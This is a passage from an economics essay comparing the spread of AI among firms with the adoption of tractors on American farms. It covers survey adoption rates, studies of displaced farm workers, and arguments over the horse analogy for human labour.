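For AI, the nearest equivalent to the farm census is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18%.

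The share of firms using AI has kept rising, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The question changed again in October, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). The new term seems to have made little difference, since the share was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first one after it.

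By this measure AI is spreading much faster than the tractor did. In 1920, 3.6% of farms had a tractor, almost the same as the share of firms using AI in September 2023. Tractors then took about seven years to reach 10% of farms, while AI took about two to reach 10% of firms, even under the older, narrower survey question. Since November 2025 the share of firms using AI has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. The share of farms with tractors grew fastest between the 1950 and 1954 censuses, by 3.3 points a year. If AI use kept growing by 8 points a year, half of American firms would be using it by about the end of 2029.

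However, most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, finds that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often including sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take any over.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but usage averaged only an hour and a half a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers date from early 2026 at the latest, so they don't reflect the models released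 since then.

The share of farms with a tractor made the change look slower than it was, because tractors supplied most of the pulling power long before most farms had one. A firm, by contrast, counts as an AI user even if one employee drafts a few emails with it, so the share of firms using AI probably makes the change look more advanced than it is.

One similarity between the two cases is that large users adopted first. The working paper puts AI use at 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Willison's chart of the same survey shows use among firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

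This also helps explain why published figures vary so much. Yotzov and colleagues find that 69% of firms use AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, and whose customers are not a cross-section of American business. Rinehart's statement that "most firms" use AI fits figures like these but not those from the Census survey, which includes many very small firms.

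### Stocks and flows of AI

All of the adoption figures above are stock measures. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives another, putting the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs at 41% in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts firms that have ever paid for AI, a total that cannot fall even if many firms cancel.

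A flow measure would cover, for example, the code that programmers add this month or the firms that open this year. The few such figures available point to faster change. Amodei reports that AI writes much of the new code at Anthropic. JPMorganChase finds that 10% of small businesses founded in 2025 had paid for AI within six months, a faster start than older firms made. But Anthropic is an AI company and hardly typical, and many of the older firms opened before there was much AI to buy.

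For tractors, the flow measure was an early sign of how the stock would change, because each time a horse died, the farmer had to choose again between a horse and a tractor. A firm's procedures don't wear out this way. An insurer can keep handling claims as it did in 2015 until a competitor or a new manager forces a change. Heavy use of AI in new firms and new code is therefore a less certain sign of what established firms will do.

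### Renting instead of buying

One reply to the tractor comparison is that adopting AI doesn't require a large purchase. A firm can subscribe for a month and cancel, so it doesn't need the kind of loan that Clarke believed Corn Belt farmers could not get on reasonable terms.

That removes one possible cause of delay, but perhaps not the main one. Manuelli and Seshadri already assume rental in their model, and adoption in it is still slow because of the tractor's quality and relative cost. Real farmers could also hire a neighbour to plough for them, yet most small farms went without a tractor for decades.

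The same model would predict very rapid adoption of AI if the benchmark price were the whole cost and AI could replace workers as easily as tractors replaced horses. With the elasticity of 5.46 that Manuelli and Seshadri estimated for tractors and horses, a 47% fall in relative cost would multiply the ratio of AI work to human work by

(1 ÷ 0.53)^5.46 ≈ 32

in a single quarter. Nothing like that has happened. Either AI is a much poorer substitute for people in jobs as firms now organise them, or the price of the model is only a small part of what AI work costs. Both are probably true, and both make reorganisation the strongest part of the tractor argument.

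Rinehart's evidence on what holds firms back is less solid. In the business surveys he collected, managers blamed scattered and poor-quality data, separate computer systems that don't share information, and the difficulty of measuring results. He warns that such surveys should be read with some skepticism. He also cites a simulation from a study of employees at the National Bank of Slovakia, where moving people to the tasks where AI helps most raised total output by more than 7%. This gain is worthwhile but small compared with what happened on farms, perhaps because the simulation only moved people among existing tasks, whereas farmers with tractors also bought land and changed what they grew.

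### The case for a fast spread

Amodei accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI. He uses farming as an example of how machines first help workers with parts of a job and later do nearly all of it. But he expects AI to move through those stages much faster, and writes that "diffusion effects merely buy us time". He suspects that AI able to do most jobs will exist in much less than five years, but allows up to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs.

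His best argument is that old firms don't all have to reorganise, because start-ups can sell them AI that fits their existing work or compete with them directly. Tractor owners who ploughed for their neighbours were farming's equivalent of the first kind of start-up. Direct competition was harder, because a farmer with a tractor could expand only when someone nearby sold or rented out land. A new software or accounting firm needs no land, and it can organise its work around AI from the day it opens.

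It does need customers who trust it and, in some industries, permission to operate. The Economist counted construction, education, health care and utilities among the heavily regulated sectors that make up a quarter of American GDP. Regulation hasn't kept AI out of health care. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using it in early October 2026, slightly above the national share. But a new hospital can't open as easily as a new software company, so existing institutions will do most of the reorganising in health care.

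## Displaced farm workers, displaced horses and the comparison with human labour

By 1960 tractors were saving American farms at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year, according to Olmstead and Rhode. At 2,000 hours per worker, that is the work of 1.72 million people, equal to 24% of farm employment in 1960 and 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

### Counting the lost work

For the years up to 1944, Olmstead and Rhode used the Department of Agriculture's estimate that tractors saved 940 million hours a year in the fields and 760 million in the care of animals. The Department made no such estimate for later years, so Olmstead and Rhode calculated how many extra hours the main crops of 1959 would have taken at the 1944 rate of work per acre. They found a difference of 1.55 billion hours before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. They credited tractors with three-quarters of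 the pre-harvest saving and none of the harvest saving. Adding the further drop in animal care brought the additional saving from tractors to 1.74 billion hours.

Leaving out the harvest makes the estimate cautious. Combines, corn pickers and cotton pickers worked better with a tractor's power take-off than behind horses, but later models had their own engines, so how much of the labour they saved should be credited to tractors depends partly on definition. Crediting tractors with all of the pre-harvest saving and a quarter of the harvest saving raises the total to 4.35 billion hours.

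Assuming a 2,000-hour year also understates the number of workers, because farm workers typically worked 1,640 to 1,790 hours a year. At 1,700 hours each, 4.35 billion hours is the work of about 2.6 million people, or roughly 40% of the fall in farm employment. This estimate still excludes the time farmers saved by growing less feed and any labour they saved by running larger and more specialised farms.

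Many of the people displaced were members of farm families rather than hired hands. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that there would have been at least 956,000 more farms without the tractor, based on the 1960 average of 1.8 workers per farm, including family members.

In *Engines of Growth*, Steckel and White (2012) estimate what the country gained from farm mechanisation by imagining the United States of 1954 without tractors, combines or mechanical pickers, but with modern seeds and fertiliser. Farmers would have had to plant more land to feed their horses, and each acre would have needed as many workers as in 1909. Farming would then have employed 14.4 million full-time workers instead of the actual 6 million. Steckel and White value the extra labour at $1.65 an hour, the average wage in goods-producing industries. After smaller adjustments for exports, stocks, pasture and fuel, they estimate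 the gain at $29.2 billion, or 8.0% of national output.

Their figure of 8.4 million workers is almost five times Olmstead and Rhode's. It covers harvest machines and the labour of growing feed, and it counts any other reduction in work per acre after 1909 as a saving from machinery. The 8% also depends on the assumption that every worker released from farming was worth $1.65 an hour elsewhere, and it can't show whether displaced farmhands found such jobs.

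### Did workers have time to adjust?

A Human Progress essay on ChatGPT (2024) concludes from the tractor's slow spread that writers, lawyers and other professionals are "probably safe from mechanization and automation a while longer". It concedes that AI is cheap to run and competes with well-paid people, which could lead employers to replace some of them.

National totals for hours worked on farms seem to support the essay. Manuelli and Seshadri report that these hours hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, then fell by 76% by 1970, or about 3.5% a year. Someone who started farm work at 20 in 1910 was 40 before total hours began to shrink.

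Farm wages halved in the early 1930s, so a farmhand who lost his job then had few good alternatives. That fall owed more to the Depression than to tractors, whose sales were also slumping. Farmhands who left in the 1940s, by contrast, did so while farm pay was doubling. Machines alone should have lowered wages by displacing workers, whereas competition from factories would have forced farmers to pay more to keep them. The rise in wages as farm employment fell therefore suggests that workers left more for jobs elsewhere than because machines replaced them.

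*Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2011) compared the pull of industry with the push from better farm technology in a model of 12 industrialised countries. It found that the pull dominated until 1920 and the push dominated later. This is a long-term trend across countries, so it doesn't rule out a strong pull from American factories in the 1940s.

French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, followed individual farm workers from the 1910 census to the 1920 census. To separate the effect of machines from other local differences, French compared counties with smooth and rugged farmland, since large equipment works badly on rough ground. Where investment in farm equipment was one standard deviation higher, wage workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to have left farming. Farmers were not significantly more likely to leave, and output per worker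 in those counties rose.

The displaced workers were no more likely to move away. They tended to take local jobs that paid less than the jobs people usually took when they left farming. By 1940 their sons were earning less than the sons of men who had left farming in less mechanised counties, while farmers' sons in the mechanised counties were earning more than their peers. The results for displaced families are less certain, because the men who left farming in mechanised counties may have differed from those who left it elsewhere in ways the census didn't record, though the two groups were equally likely to be literate, which is some reassurance.

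French then used these estimates in a model of the whole labour market, in which 84% of people gained over their lifetimes from farm mechanisation and 16% lost. The losses equalled 11% of the total gains, so the winners could have compensated the losers and kept most of their gains.

In 1920 fewer than 4% of farms had a tractor, yet new equipment of all kinds had already pushed wage workers into worse jobs. This timing is a problem for the Human Progress argument, because slow national adoption did not protect a labourer whose own employer bought equipment early.

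Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, followed Midwestern men and boys from 1910 to 1930 and 1940. She used the share of land in small grains in 1910 to predict where tractors would spread, because early tractors suited those crops. If tractors had spread in their county, men working on farms in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930 and more likely to have left the labour force. The effect was smaller by 1940. Farm boys under 18 were more likely to be working in agriculture, perhaps because they could learn to work with the new machines. Eisner concludes that the adjustment took place between generations rather than within a working life.

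The boys were not clearly better off. By 1940 they had lower wages and less schooling than similar boys in counties with fewer tractors, though more of them had income from sources other than wages. One of Eisner's statistical checks raises doubts about whether crop mix affected these men only through tractors.

Her earlier draft, Eisner (2019), uses local totals. For every farm resident exposed to tractors, 0.4 had left the farm by 1930, while local manufacturing added 0.2 jobs. Farm residents include children, so the gap doesn't mean that half of those who left were unemployed. The thesis finds no strong tendency to migrate, but people could leave a farm without leaving the county.

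What farmhands did after losing their jobs depended heavily on who else was hiring, and during the Depression they could no longer leave farming in the usual way. Boone and Wilse-Samson find in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* that mechanised farm areas lost jobs and people in the 1930s, and that many of those who left went to poorer farms where they could at least grow food. Like French, they compare smooth and rugged land, and they find that the difference in terrain affected migration only during the Depression. This fits French's result for the 1910s, when displaced workers changed jobs but stayed where they were.

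The slow spread of tractors therefore gave a farmer's son years to learn about them or choose another trade. It did much less for a middle-aged labourer, and very little for one who lost his job in 1932.

### AI and jobs so far

Rinehart reports that the best research so far, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, finds that AI has affected only workers aged 20 to 25 in software and customer service. Wages for mid-career workers in the same fields are still rising. Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale examined the data behind the monthly employment reports and found "no strong evidence" of an effect.

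The two findings are compatible. If the affected group makes up 1% of all workers and a fifth of them lose their jobs, total employment falls by 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation.

If Brynjolfsson's result holds up, AI is hurting a different age group than the tractor did. Eisner found that older workers lost their jobs while newcomers adapted. With AI, newcomers seem to be hurt most, perhaps because firms can most easily automate the simple tasks they once gave to beginners. Young people can change careers more easily than a 45-year-old farmhand could, but if firms stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced staff.

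Software is a useful test because AI is already good at it and few regulations protect the jobs. Willison (2026) discusses an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of ability. They expect most other professions to be even better protected. The lack of mass layoffs so far is evidence that today's models are not enough to cause them, but it is weaker evidence about better models or about hiring. For example, New York's layoff notices have included a box for employers to disclose the use of AI since March 2025, but the notices don't cover people a firm never hired.

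By 1930 tractors already supplied 40% of the pulling power on American farms, but the large fall in hours of farm work came later. A technology's early effect on employment can therefore be a poor guide to its later effect.

### The horse as a stand-in for people

Leontief compared people with the horses rather than the farmhands, to argue that a long history of machines creating work doesn't guarantee that they always will. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) puts the American horse population at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, a more than sixfold increase during the age of steam. Railways took over long journeys but brought more goods to stations, and horses hauled those goods the rest of the way. Someone looking back from 1910 could reasonably have concluded that new machines increased the demand for horses.

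Leontief was writing in the early 1980s, when American unemployment passed 10% and seemed to settle at a higher level after each recession. It has mostly stayed far below 10% since, and his forecast has so far failed. Forecasts that horses would be replaced also failed until the petrol engine arrived.

Andy Jones's essay *Horses* (December 2025) uses the same history to argue that steady technical progress can end in sudden replacement. Jones writes that 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The farm records show a slower decline. Olmstead and Rhode's figures for animal power on farms, which include mules, fall by 53% over those years. The number of horses and mules on farms took from 1918 to 1960 to fall by about 90%, from 26.7 million to just under 3 million.

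Jones's chart may show horses per person, but that would not fully explain the gap. The human population grew by about 23% between 1930 and 1950, so a 53% fall in total becomes a fall of about 62% per person. City horses don't explain the gap either, because only about 380,000 horses remained off farms by 1925. The decline was still steep once it began, with animal power dropping by 78% between 1940 and 1960.

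#### Horses could do only one thing

Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, objects that horses disappeared because they were specialised, not because they were unskilled. Horses could offer only physical force, whereas most low-paid jobs now mix physical, mental and social tasks, and someone who loses one such job can do many others. By this reasoning, accountants are more like the horses than truck drivers are. Horton's example is the driver of a light truck, who earned about $16 an hour at the time and could have found similar pay in customer service, construction or warehouse work. An accountant on $36 an hour had few comparable jobs to go to without retraining.

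The history of the tractor weakens this objection. Farm horses did many different jobs, which protected them only until manufacturers built tractors that could do nearly all of those jobs. A mix of tasks delays replacement but prevents it only if machines remain unable to do some of the tasks.

French's results also conflict with Horton's view of who is vulnerable. The unskilled farm labourers found other work, as Horton would predict, but at lower pay, while the farmers they had worked for did better. Horton's argument also depends on related jobs surviving. If AI learns accounting, customer service and office administration at about the same time, people displaced from each will compete for the remaining jobs.

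#### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer the horse comparison with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even if a machine is better at everything, people can specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Albrecht makes a version of this argument, saying that spending tends to shift towards work that is hard to automate.

Comparative advantage gives a worker something useful to do, but that work may not pay enough to live on. Suppose a horse can plough 2 acres a day or haul 6 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 12 acres or haul 96 ton-miles. The horse gives up 3 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, and the tractor gives up 8, so the horse should plough. When the horse ploughs 2 acres, it saves the tractor a sixth of a day, which is enough time to haul 16 ton-miles. At 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth 80 cents a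 day. If its feed, stabling and care cost a dollar a day, the farmer is better off without it.

People also need a minimum income to live on, and AI could push the value of some work below that minimum. Copies of an AI model are quick to make, so employers wouldn't have to ration its time the way a farmer with only one tractor does. If AI can do a job for $1,000 a year, including the cost of checking its work, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same result.

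Tractors were close but imperfect substitutes for horses, and they still took almost all the work. AI's advantage over people varies a lot from task to task today, which is one argument that the two will never be perfect substitutes. Even if that is right, AI could still take almost all the work people do.

#### Where the savings go

Albrecht's main objection is that demand for human labour would fall to zero only if people spent every dollar, including the money AI saves them, on things made without human work at any stage, from design to delivery. When factories made goods cheap, Americans spent more on health care, education and restaurants, and services now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Albrecht also points out that labour's share of income is higher in the industries that buy the most software (67%) than in those that buy the least (55%).

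To show how hard it would be to reach zero, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy completely. If the other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30% of that money pays for human work, labour still receives

0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%

of all spending. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends entirely on the assumed 15% and 30%.

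Zero is also too strict a test, because human labour could avoid collapse as Albrecht defines it and most people could still be unable to live on their wages. In 1960, farms still had about 11% of their peak number of horses. If labour's share fell from 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to become 13 times as large to keep total pay the same, which would take about 27 years at 10% growth a year.

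The historical shift to services is good evidence that people keep wanting things when goods get cheap. It is weaker evidence that they will want things made by people, because the machines that lowered the price of goods could not teach or give legal advice, whereas AI can already do some of both.

Albrecht discusses a related argument by the economist Philip Trammell that even if people start out preferring human services, AI will keep inventing alternatives that each take some of their spending. Trammell compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from half of the soda market to less than a fifth over decades of new drinks. Albrecht replies that AI would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. He also cites experiments in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by 21%.

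Horse numbers eventually recovered in part because people still wanted real horses. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, a fifth of the old peak, with more of them on farms than in 1960. People kept almost all of them for recreation.

#### What people can do that horses couldn't

Some differences between people and horses matter. People can learn to use the new machines, as Eisner's farm boys apparently did. They can also vote for taxes and benefits that share the gains. Breeders raised fewer horses when demand fell, but people who lose their jobs still need an income.

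People can also own the machines. If AI makes the economy much richer, its owners will have more to spend, and some of that will pay for human work. But the income from ownership goes only to the owners. On the farms French studied, both the farmer and the hired man could have learned to work with the new equipment, but the farmer was more likely to own it, and the gains went to his family.
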